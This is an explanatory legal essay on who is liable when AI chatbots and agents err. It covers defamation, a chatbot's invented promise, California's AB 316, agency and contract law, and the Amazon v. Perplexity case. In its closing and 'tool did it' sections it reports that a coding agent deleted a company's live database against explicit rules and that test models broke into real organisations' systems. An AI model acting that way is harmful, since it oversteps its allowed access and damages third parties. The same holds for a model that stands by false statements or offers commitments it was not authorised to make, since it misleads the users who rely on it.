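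In American law, a defamation claimant must generally prove a false and damaging statement of fact about them, its communication to someone else, fault by the publisher, and harm, which the law sometimes presumes. On 19 May 2025, Georgia trial judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment because Walters had failed on three of these points, each of which was enough to defeat the claim. None of her grounds was that ChatGPT, rather than OpenAI, had made the statement.

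The judge first held that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. As Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains, ChatGPT had told Riehl that it had no internet access and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date, and OpenAI's terms warned of errors. Riehl was also familiar with the lawsuit and had seen ChatGPT invent things before.

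On fault, Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. He argued that releasing a product known to make things up was negligent. The judge answered that such a rule would impose strict liability, because no amount of care could protect a developer. She also found that Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. Walters admitted in his deposition that he had suffered no harm. He could not claim punitive damages, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

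Before the ruling, Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins with "I don't know if this is true or not, but…", according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. The comparison is apt because a warning to the listener does little for the person the gossip is about. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, has little sympathy for the suit but notes that if such disclaimers are enough, claims of this kind cannot succeed. He adds that OpenAI, as the market leader, more or less sets the industry standard the judge used to measure its care.

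The ruling on meaning is narrower than that, because it depended on an experienced reader whom ChatGPT had told, in that conversation, that it could not read the document. If Riehl had believed the answer and cancelled an event with Walters, the first and third grounds would both have looked different. The ruling on fault would affect more claimants, because even a private person in Georgia has to prove negligence. The Munich publisher did not have to prove fault, because it sought no damages, and German law allows an order to stop a false statement without such proof. Complaining at once, as the publisher did, would still help an American claimant, because a company that keeps generating an accusation after seeing proof that it is false will find it much harder to deny fault. Walters's lawyer told reporters that they were considering their options, but no appeal seems to have followed.

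### A promise of 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a Chinese user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot's replies described a campus that did not exist and, after he objected, repeated that it did. A later reply offered him 100,000 yuan if the information proved wrong. After he supplied the university's admissions information, the chatbot's reply acknowledged the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, where he filed a claim for 9,999 yuan.

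The court dismissed the claim in December 2025 and publicised the decision on the 29th, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations* (2026). The judgment itself was not public when CTILS wrote. Under Chinese law, a promise binds someone only if it is their declaration of intent, meaning an outward expression of a will to be legally bound. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) reports four reasons why the chatbot's offer was not its operator's declaration:

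- An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be anyone's agent, representative or messenger.
- The operator had not used the model as a tool to set or convey its own intentions.
- Ordinary social expectations and business practice did not make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the operator had ever indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated.

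The first reason proves little by itself, because a letter is not a legal person either and companies make binding offers by letter. The conclusion rests mainly on the second reason, which is compatible with the instrument rule. The offer came from the operator's program, but nobody had set the program up to award compensation. In *Bockhorst*, by contrast, State Farm used its computer to reinstate policies.

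Liang also claimed that the false information had made him miss a chance to apply. The court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so he had to prove fault. It held that an operator must keep out illegal content, warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy. The operator had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen, and its system looked up documents before answering. Liang had no evidence of a loss, and the court found that the error had not affected his application decisions. Neither side appealed.

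### Whether Hangzhou conflicts with Moffatt

The two decisions mostly concern different questions. Moffatt complained that an airline had given careless information about its own refunds, whereas Liang mainly argued that the operator had bound itself to pay. If Air Canada's chatbot had offered C$100,000 for any mistake, a passenger could hardly have relied on that reasonably, and would have lost nothing by it. If the Hangzhou court had considered Air Canada's 90-day refund window, its second and third reasons would have been much weaker, because an airline puts a chatbot on its website to tell customers about its terms, and a refund window is an ordinary term.

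The two rulings differ on carelessness. The Canadian tribunal more or less inferred it from the wrong answer, while the Hangzhou court looked at the operator's precautions and excused the error. Part of the difference is due to the chatbots' different purposes. An airline can check its chatbot against its own fare rules, but the operator of a general chatbot cannot check everything the software might generate about every university. Even so, an airline with good warnings and industry-standard software would probably have a better chance of avoiding liability in Hangzhou than in British Columbia.

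### Working through a disputed answer

The claimant should first save the answer, with the question and the date, because the same question may produce different text later. Moffatt had a screenshot, and the Munich publisher had emails with the overviews attached, which helped when Google would not admit that the overviews had appeared.

1. Decide who a reasonable reader would think was speaking. On a company's own site, about its own services, that is the company, whoever built the software. If the answer clearly quotes a named outsider, the reader may attribute the statement to the outsider, provided that the outsider really made it.

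2. Classify what the text stated. A false fact about the company's own business suggests negligent misrepresentation or a consumer protection claim, and a false fact about another person suggests defamation. For a promise, ask whether the company used the chatbot to state or agree terms. The 90-day refund could be both a fact and a promise, and a lawyer should usually plead it as both.

3. Ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the answer, and what the claimant did because of it. A plausible answer on a point that the company ought to know is the strongest. Anyone who had already found the correct information, as Liang had by the time he sued, will struggle from that point on. In a defamation claim, ask instead whether the people who read the statement would have believed it.

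4. Read the warning and see what it covered, who saw it and when. "AI can make mistakes" on a welcome page gives a customer little reason to doubt a specific answer about refunds. "Check the refund page before you book", placed beside the answer, gives a good one. A link without that advice did not save Air Canada. In a defamation claim the warning never reached the victim, so it matters only to how readers understood the text and to whether the company took care.

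Suppose Ms Ortega asks the chatbot on the county's website how long she has to challenge the loss of her care. The chatbot answers 90 days, but the limit is 30, and she files on day 60. A reasonable reader would take the answer as the county's, since it concerns the county's procedure. She relies on it by waiting, and a small disclaimer about possible errors at the bottom of the page would not have led her to look up the regulation.

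Her case is harder because the defendant is a public body, and American courts are reluctant to let wrong official advice override a statute. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court refused a man federal benefits that the law did not allow him, although officials had misinformed him about the rules. Ms Ortega would do better to ask the county to accept her late appeal than to sue for money. The appeal would seek a hearing on care she may still be entitled to, and she can argue that the county did not give her fair notice because it misstated its own deadline.

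## Testing the defence that the tool did it

Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions is the best-known version of the "it was the tool" defence, and one of the weakest. Defendants also argue that the vendor built the software, that nobody intended the result, that the software only gave advice, or that nobody made a decision at all. Courts have to consider these arguments separately because they apply to different claims and some succeed.

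### The machine acted on its own

A careless defendant can sometimes escape liability for negligence if somebody else's independent and unforeseeable act, called a superseding cause, came between the carelessness and the injury. A company whose AI agent did something nobody asked for may want a court to see the agent's act as a superseding cause. But the instrument rule treats the agent as the company's own tool, so its act does not count as somebody else's.

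California has put that answer into a statute. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in force since 1 January 2026, covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can show that other people or companies were at fault (FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, pointed to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), but the text is not limited to chatbots or their makers.

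The definition covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. A program that adds up fixed dollar amounts, as Idaho's did, arguably does not do this. That gap should matter little, since nobody could seriously claim that such a program acted on its own.

The forbidden argument is harder to separate from the permitted ones. Suppose the 40 unexplained cancellations described earlier happened in a California county. The county could not tell a jury that the software cancelled the care by itself and that the county is therefore not responsible. It could still argue that the 40 people would have lost their care anyway, or that it had tested the system on thousands of files and had no reason to expect this failure. An expert supporting the second argument would say almost what the statute forbids, that the model did something nobody had told it to do. The county could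 use that testimony to argue that it was careful, but not that the software was responsible in its place.

So AB 316 gives little help to a plaintiff who has to prove negligence and has no evidence of it. The law firm Baker Botts likewise reads the statute as removing one argument without creating strict liability, and advises companies to keep the test results and monitoring logs that would show reasonable care. Because AB 316 is a state law, it should not affect defences to federal claims, such as those under section 1983 or Title VII.

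Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, has reached a similar position without a new statute. Speaking in Austin on 25 September 2026, he said he would keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing" of AI agents. He said companies had announced that their agents broke loose, but the audit trails showed that the agents had been instructed to do what they did. He concluded that the "man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct" (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*).

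A company that expects to explain itself to the FTC should take the chairman's conference remarks seriously. Within days, the press reported that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR over agents that had operated outside their test environments, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. But the remarks bind no court, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, and private plaintiffs cannot sue under the FTC Act.

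The hammer comparison also doesn't fit every incident. Brinsa describes a coding agent that deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026, although the company had given it explicit safety rules. Nobody told the agent to do this, so the case for holding somebody responsible has to rest on the agent's access, which included a credential that could delete the data.

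### The vendor built it

The defence that the tool did it usually fails as a complete answer. It failed for the cosmetic clinic in Hamm, and it does not excuse an employer or a lender. AB 316 has the same effect in California, because it covers a business that merely "used" the system as well as the company that developed it.

The defence can succeed completely if the claim requires the deployer itself to have been careless. A clinic that bought well-reviewed software and tested it on its own records may have taken reasonable care, even if a hidden defect later harmed a patient. The patient would then have to sue the vendor.

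Vendors argue that the customer did it. CoreLogic won with this argument in the Second Circuit because the landlord had chosen the screening criteria. Ferguson has some sympathy with the argument. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake consumer reviews. Brinsa reports his view that a supplier of a product with lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. His hammer remark therefore does not mean that a toolmaker is always liable. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

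More often both companies were at fault to some degree, and "the vendor built it" becomes an argument about percentages.

### Dividing a $100,000 loss in California

Suppose a private home-care company in California plans its visits with a vendor's software. The software drops a patient from the schedule, nobody notices, and he falls while alone. His medical bills and lost earnings come to $100,000. The jury puts 60% of the fault on the care company for not checking the schedule, 30% on the vendor for a defect it should have caught, and 10% on the patient, who had an emergency number and didn't call it. The jury assigns no fault to the software because AB 316 preserves evidence about the fault of any other "person or entity", and a program is neither.

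The first step is to deduct the patient's own share of the fault. The Civil Code's general rule on carelessness, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes in its analysis of AB 316, makes an exception to the extent that injured people brought the injury on themselves. Since *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), California courts have applied this by reducing the award in proportion to the claimant's fault, so the patient can recover $90,000.

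He can collect the full $90,000 from the care company. In California, defendants who together cause an injury are jointly and severally liable for economic damages such as medical bills and lost pay, so each owes the whole recoverable sum, though the claimant can collect it only once. The care company can then seek the vendor's 30% share, $30,000, through equitable indemnity, which the California Supreme Court adapted to percentages of fault in *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978). That leaves the care company paying $60,000. If the vendor is bankrupt, the care company bears all $90,000.

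For pain and distress, however, Proposition 51, which voters passed in 1986, makes each defendant pay only its own percentage of the damages. If the jury added $50,000 for distress, the patient could collect $30,000 from the care company and $15,000 from the vendor, and he would bear the loss if the vendor were bankrupt. California courts have refused this protection to defendants that owed a duty they could not delegate, so a claimant who shows that the deployer owed such a duty may be able to collect the vendor's $15,000 from it as well.

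The contract between the two companies can change the second half of the calculation. The table uses the same $100,000 loss and assumes that the patient collects from the care company.

| Contract term | Patient collects | Care company recovers from vendor | Care company finally bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $90,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Vendor's liability capped at $20,000 | $90,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
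| Vendor indemnifies the care company, even for the care company's own negligence | $90,000 | $90,000 | $0 |
| The same indemnity, capped at $20,000 | $90,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Care company indemnifies the vendor, even for the vendor's own negligence | $90,000 | $0 | $90,000 |

The wording on negligence is worth paying a lawyer for. If an indemnity clause doesn't mention the protected party's own negligence, California courts tend to read it as excluding that party's active negligence, and not checking the schedule might well count as active. An express clause also generally replaces the equitable right to indemnity. A care company that signed a vague clause could therefore recover less than the $30,000 it would have recovered with no clause.

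How much a cap protects the vendor depends on its wording and on whom the patient pursues. If he collects the $90,000 from the vendor, the vendor can recover $60,000 from the care company and is left bearing $30,000. The cap doesn't reduce that amount, because it limits what the vendor owes its customer, not what the vendor owes the patient.

An early settlement can matter as much as the contract. If the vendor pays the patient $10,000 before trial and a judge finds that the settlement was made in good faith, the care company's bill falls to $80,000. The care company then loses its equitable claim against the vendor but keeps any claim under an express indemnity clause.

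### Nobody intended the result

This defence fails against most of the claims described so far, because they do not require intent. It is much stronger against claims that do, because the people involved may have had none. Workday defeated the intentional discrimination claims on this ground in 2024. Hacking claims face the same difficulty. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm testified in the Senate that civil and criminal hacking statutes extend poorly to AI agents. The main federal statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally, and a company whose agent entered someone else's system on its own can truthfully say that nobody there meant it to. Texas's AI statute, which took effect on the same day as AB 316, also requires intent, and Baker Botts contrasts the two laws by pointing to the Texas statute's emphasis on intentional misconduct.

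One response is to look at the intent of the person who set up the software. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) gives a careful account of how to do this. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did most of the routine buying and selling that kept its market active. B2C2 was a trading firm whose software placed orders there without human involvement. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which could no longer read prices from other exchanges. Fewer orders were then available on Quoine's exchange. The exchange's software flagged two customers trading with borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

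That price came from B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, who had written a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether into the program so that it would keep running if the market was empty. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine replied that the trades were void because the two customers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known it. In Singapore, one party's mistake about a fundamental term can undo a contract if the other party knew about it, or in some cases should have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew these trades were happening. Quoine asked the court to imagine the traders meeting on an exchange floor, where anyone would have seen the price was absurd. The majority refused, because the parties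 had chosen to let algorithms make their contracts and had given up the chance to check each trade before it was made.

The majority examined Boonen's state of mind instead. It asked whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. It considered his knowledge from the programming up to the moment of the contract, so a person who discovered the mistake later and left the program running to profit from it could not rely on having been innocent when writing it. B2C2 won the contract claim because the customers had made no mistake about a term, and the court found neither the required knowledge nor unconscionable conduct. The court decided by four judges to one, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court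 of Appeal* (2020). B2C2's separate claim for breach of trust failed.

The test depends on a feature of B2C2's software that most current AI lacks. The program was deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output, and Boonen had typed the disputed price himself. The law firm Kingsley Napley, commenting on the trial ruling, said the case might have been much harder if the computer had set its own price limits. No engineer at an AI company wrote the sentence or score that a language model produces, so there may be nobody who can explain why the model produced it.

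Suppose a personnel manager learns that her screening software gives low ratings to almost everyone over 55. If she leaves it on because she prefers younger staff, a court can find intent in that choice, whoever trained the model. If she leaves it on to save money, she knows about the effect but lacks the purpose that discrimination law requires, so the defence succeeds against a claim of intentional discrimination. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to presume that software intends the foreseeable results of its actions would close that gap, but no court has to adopt it.

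A regulator can also look for the purpose in the product's design. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described a proposed FTC policy statement under which an incorrect output does not necessarily violate the FTC Act by itself, but a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's outputs to serve an undisclosed objective. Under that approach, a company probably would not violate the Act if its chatbot recommended the wrong hotel by accident, but it might if it had secretly tuned the chatbot to favour hotels that pay it.

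### The tool only advised

The argument that a person, not the tool, made the decision helps deployers less often than they use it. It does not affect attribution, because a county official's decision is also the county's. It does answer the complaint that a person should have decided and did not. UnitedHealth needs it because its plan documents promised that a clinician would decide.

A deployer can also help its defence by showing that the output made no difference, as in *Loomis*. But the decision-maker's own reasons then come under examination. An employer that says its recruiter ignored the software's rating will have to call the recruiter as a witness, and the recruiter may not remember the applicant.

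The argument that the tool only advised is stronger for vendors, because the adviser and the decision-maker are different parties. It still fails if the customer could not or did not depart from the advice, as the Court of Justice reasoned about SCHUFA's scores. A high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence, because people ought to agree with a tool that is usually right. The files the tool got wrong are more informative. If a later audit finds 20 bad recommendations among 200 and the reviewer had accepted all 20, it is hard to argue that the tool only advised.

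### Nobody made a decision

This argument succeeded against a taxpayer in an Australian case. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. After telephone conversations with Pintarich and the accountant, an officer named Celantano typed some details into a template, and a computer system generated a letter that went out on 8 December without Celantano reading it. The letter said the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, about A$318,000 less than the account had shown, and that this included the interest. Pintarich paid on time, but in May 2016 the office cancelled only a very small part of the interest and held him liable for the rest.

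Pintarich argued that the letter was already a decision, so the office could not decide the matter again. He lost by two judges to one in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). All three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, accepted the lump sum in full settlement. But the majority held that no decision had been made, because a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it (AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018)). Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

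Justice Kerr, dissenting, accepted that decisions generally involve both elements but thought that people sometimes decide without any explicit mental engagement, or decide something they did not intend. Courts have a rule for correcting slips in their own orders, which presupposes that an order containing a slip is still an order. He also noted that Pintarich had no reason to suspect that the letter was anything other than the outcome of his request. His view is more convincing for a letter that an authorised officer caused to be sent, since only the tax office could know what the officer had been thinking. But the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because it had insufficient prospects of success (Campbell (2018), in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*), so the majority's reasoning stands. The tax office has since endorsed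 that reasoning in a statement that Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* calls troubling.

The defence could let an agency automate its letters and then disown the ones it regrets. It could also put judicial review at risk, because the main Australian statute for challenging federal agencies applies to a "decision", and an automated output might not count as one. The journal article *Deliberation and automation* argues for a flexible, modern reading of that word. In some areas, such as social security, Parliament has dealt with the problem by treating a computer's decision as an official's.

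The argument is much weaker when the letter takes something away. An agency that says nobody decided to cut off a benefit has admitted that nobody with authority cut it off. If the county told a judge that no one had decided to end care for the 40 people whose packages the software cancelled overnight, those people could ask the judge to restore their care immediately. They would not need to show that anyone made a decision for their due process claim either, because due process protects them from losing care without a fair procedure, however the loss happened.

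## Deciding who answers when an AI agent exceeds its instructions

When an AI agent does something expensive, its deployer will often say, truthfully, that it told the agent not to. Lawyers look first to agency law because it sometimes lets an employer avoid responsibility when a human agent disobeys. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), a Ninth Circuit case about an AI shopping assistant, the judges noted that there was little or no case law on who is responsible for such software.

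### A buyer with a $5,000 limit

Suppose a small chain of bicycle shops employs Sam as its buyer. The owner tells him to restock helmets and spend up to $5,000. Sam orders 1,000 at $50 each, and the supplier ships the full $50,000 order, though the business needed only 100 helmets.

Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. Sam could not reasonably have believed that the owner wanted him to spend ten times the limit, so he had no actual authority for this order. But if he had placed ten orders of $5,000, and the owner had never made clear whether the limit applied to each order or to the whole season, he might reasonably have read it as a limit per order, and the shop would then owe for all ten.

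Apparent authority depends on what the supplier reasonably believed, and that belief must come from something the principal did. If the owner gave Sam the title of head buyer and paid without complaint for a $40,000 order last year, a limit the supplier never heard of does not protect the shop. If every earlier order was below $5,000, a careful supplier would have phoned the owner, and the shop is probably not bound. Sam's assurance that the owner had approved the purchase would not help the supplier, because agents cannot create authority by claiming to have it.

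A supplier who loses on the question of authority can usually still sue Sam, because a person who makes a contract in somebody else's name implicitly promises that they have the power to do so. Under the American Law Institute's older Restatement, from 1958, a supplier who accepts the smaller order could also hold the shop to the 100 helmets Sam was allowed to buy, because only the quantity was wrong.

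Scope of employment applies to torts, where the $5,000 limit matters much less. Suppose Sam logs in to the supplier's ordering site and cancels a rival shop's reservation to free up stock. His employer would probably have to compensate the rival, even if the owner had forbidden it, because Sam was still doing his job. If he did it to get helmets for his own online business, the shop would have a defence because he was not serving any purpose of the shop's.

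### The same order placed by software

Now the owner replaces Sam with an AI agent and types the same instruction. The tests for actual authority and scope depend on the agent's state of mind, but a program has no beliefs to judge as reasonable and no side business to serve. A court could ask what a sensible person would have understood by the instruction, but that only tests how well the owner wrote it.

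Under the instrument rule the court can skip these questions. The rule treats software as a tool, so the order is the shop's, as though the owner had typed it, and the $5,000 limit does not affect the supplier. The shop then has to rely on the law of mistake. American contract law lets a party cancel a contract over its own serious mistake if it did not bear the risk of that mistake and either the other side had reason to know of it or enforcement would be unconscionable. The supplier will argue that the shop took the risk by giving software a payment account with no spending limit.

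| Facts | Sam places the order | Software places the order |
|---|---|---|
| The shop has paid for orders this large before | The shop is bound through apparent authority | The shop is bound |
| Every earlier order was below $5,000, and the supplier's clerk was surprised but shipped anyway | The shop is probably not bound, and the supplier can sue Sam | The order is the shop's, but the shop may be able to cancel it for mistake |
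| The message to the supplier included "the owner has approved this" | The claim adds nothing unless the owner did something to support it | The claim is the shop's own statement, so it is harder to argue that the supplier should have suspected a mistake |
| The limit could have meant $5,000 for each of ten orders | The shop is bound because Sam had actual authority | The shop is bound, and the supplier had nothing to notice |

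The results for Sam and for software differ less than the doctrines do, because both usually depend on whether the supplier should have been suspicious. The main difference is the burden of proof. The supplier must show that Sam had real or apparent authority, whereas with software the shop must show that it made a mistake that entitles it to escape the contract.

If a court instead treated the program as a legal agent and found that it had no authority, the supplier would have nobody to sue, because a program cannot make good on a promise. This is a strong practical reason to prefer the instrument rule here.

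The shop may owe less than $50,000 even if it is bound. If it refuses the helmets and the supplier resells them in a reasonable way at $44 each, the supplier can claim the $6 difference on each of the 1,000 helmets, or $6,000, plus its expenses.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

Every American state except New York has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Its drafters used the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, but their official comments treat the program as a tool.

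Section 14 allows two such programs to form a contract even if no person on either side knew about it. The shop therefore cannot escape the order merely because nobody read it. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which, according to the comments, includes the acts of the person's electronic agent. The record's effect depends on the context and any agreement between the parties. If the supply contract requires the owner's signature on orders above $10,000, a larger order that the agent sends without one is still attributed to the shop but may have no effect.

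Section 10 covers errors. The official comments give an example very like the helmets, in which a buyer who wants 100 widgets types 1,000, or the buyer's computer system changes the figure. If the parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one side followed it, that side can cancel if the other would have caught the error by following it too. So if the supplier had agreed to read back large orders and wait for a reply, and then didn't, the shop could probably cancel. The supplier might object that nothing went wrong in transmission, because the order arrived exactly as the shop's software generated it.

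A separate rule in section 10 protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. A customer who types 50 instead of 5 on the shop's website can cancel if the site gave no chance to correct the entry and the customer reports the error promptly, returns the goods and has not benefited from them. The rule does not protect the shop from errors made by its own program, which fall under the ordinary law of mistake.

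The drafters assumed that programs would work within preset limits. In the comments, they recognized that autonomous programs might appear during the statute's lifetime, and they left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. They wrote no rule on unexpected actions.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed, and otherwise to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under Article 8, for example, a supplier may not rely on an order placed by a shop's AI agent if the shop could not reasonably have expected the order and the supplier knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, that the shop did not expect it.

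This is a sensible division of responsibility, since the order binds the shop by default but the supplier cannot exploit an obvious malfunction. But the shop must meet both conditions to escape the order, and the first becomes harder to meet as such failures become better known. An owner who has read about agents overspending may struggle to show that a $50,000 order was unforeseeable.

If the supplier also uses software, its system may accept the order within seconds, before anyone at the supplier has had a chance to be suspicious. A court could follow Singapore's approach in *Quoine* and examine the people who set up the supplier's system, asking, for example, whether they included any check on unusual quantities. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which expects chains of agents from different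 vendors to make responsibility even harder to assign.

### Whose permission a shopping agent needs

An AI agent takes instructions from its user but often acts on somebody else's website, whose owner may not want it there. Amazon raised that issue against Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an optional assistant. A customer can tell the assistant to find a product on Amazon through the customer's own account. The assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store.

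Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, and a similar California law. In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted a preliminary injunction after finding strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August.

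The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Judge Milan Smith reasoned that "whoever" means a person or a company, and that the assistant, however advanced, is a tool. On the evidence so far, the customer accessed Amazon with the tool's help. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The panel added that courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's reading might expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

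The court in effect applied the instrument rule, but that rule does not determine whether the customer or Perplexity is the tool's user. The customer asks for a kettle, and Perplexity's servers work out the steps. On that description, Perplexity has at least as good a claim to be the user. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, made a similar objection. It said the judges had failed to credit evidence of Perplexity's control and had left "profound uncertainty" about when an operator answers for its agent.

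The judges kept the ruling narrow. They left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the assistant enough to count as the one accessing Amazon. They also said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. So a shopper whose assistant ordered ten televisions could still argue that Perplexity had been careless.

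If the customer is the user, though, the customer is also the obvious person to pursue. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues on agency principles that targeting users may be the more appropriate remedy, and notes that Amazon suspended customers' accounts at first but then changed its mind. The article also discusses *Ryanair v. Booking Holdings*, where a court refused to dismiss a claim that a company could be vicariously liable for directing or inducing someone else's hacking violation. That theory still requires someone to have committed a violation, and a customer who logs in to their own account probably hasn't.

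MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the Ninth Circuit turned down Amazon's next request and left the August ruling in place. Amazon then changed its approach and, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and users who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate the conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed".

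The August ruling expressly left Amazon free to control access through those terms. An agent may therefore have enough permission to avoid violating the hacking statute and still put its user in breach of contract. The bicycle shop should check its supplier's terms before letting software place orders, because if they ban automated buyers, the supplier would have its own complaint against the shop.

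### Agents that went wrong in 2026

The 2026 incidents that attracted the most attention involved damage and intrusion rather than shopping, and the company in the headlines was not always the deployer.

In April, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding tool Cursor, which was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway, which hosted the data. PocketOS was the deployer because it was using the tool on its own systems. A rental firm that lost bookings would naturally sue PocketOS, which could then try to pass on some of the cost.

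Railway responded through Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which says the company recovered all the data and now lets customers undo any deletion within 48 hours. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's process for issuing credentials had led users to take more access than their work needed. At that point neither Cursor nor Anthropic had publicly addressed its part in the loss, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

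In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that three Anthropic models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests run with an outside firm, Irregular. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had searched for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that several of its own models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that a wider search later found four cases at Anthropic, all in tests built by Irregular, and that Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

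No customer was involved in these tests. Anthropic and OpenAI had developed the models and were using them for their own purposes, so each was both developer and deployer. Irregular may have been a deployer too, if it ran the tests as part of its own business. The Anthropic models were told to attack practice targets in what was described to them as a simulation, but a human error put real companies within reach, so they did not exceed their instructions in the way Sam did.

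Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, writes that nobody is quite sure who is liable when an agent breaks into a company on its own. That doubt is justified for the hacking statute, which requires intent, but overstated for negligence, because leaving a test environment connected to the internet is a familiar kind of carelessness. The harder problem for the affected companies may be the economic loss rule, under which many American courts refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial harm between parties with no contract.

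Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the company's response to incidents as decisions that put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. This promise concerns the company's own conduct and gives nobody a right to compensation.

### Negligence with foreseeability

Most American claims about such accidents are currently for negligence, so the claimant must show that the deployer failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly the court describes it. Probably nobody at PocketOS expected its coding agent to delete the live database, but it was foreseeable that an agent able to reach a powerful credential would one day misuse it.

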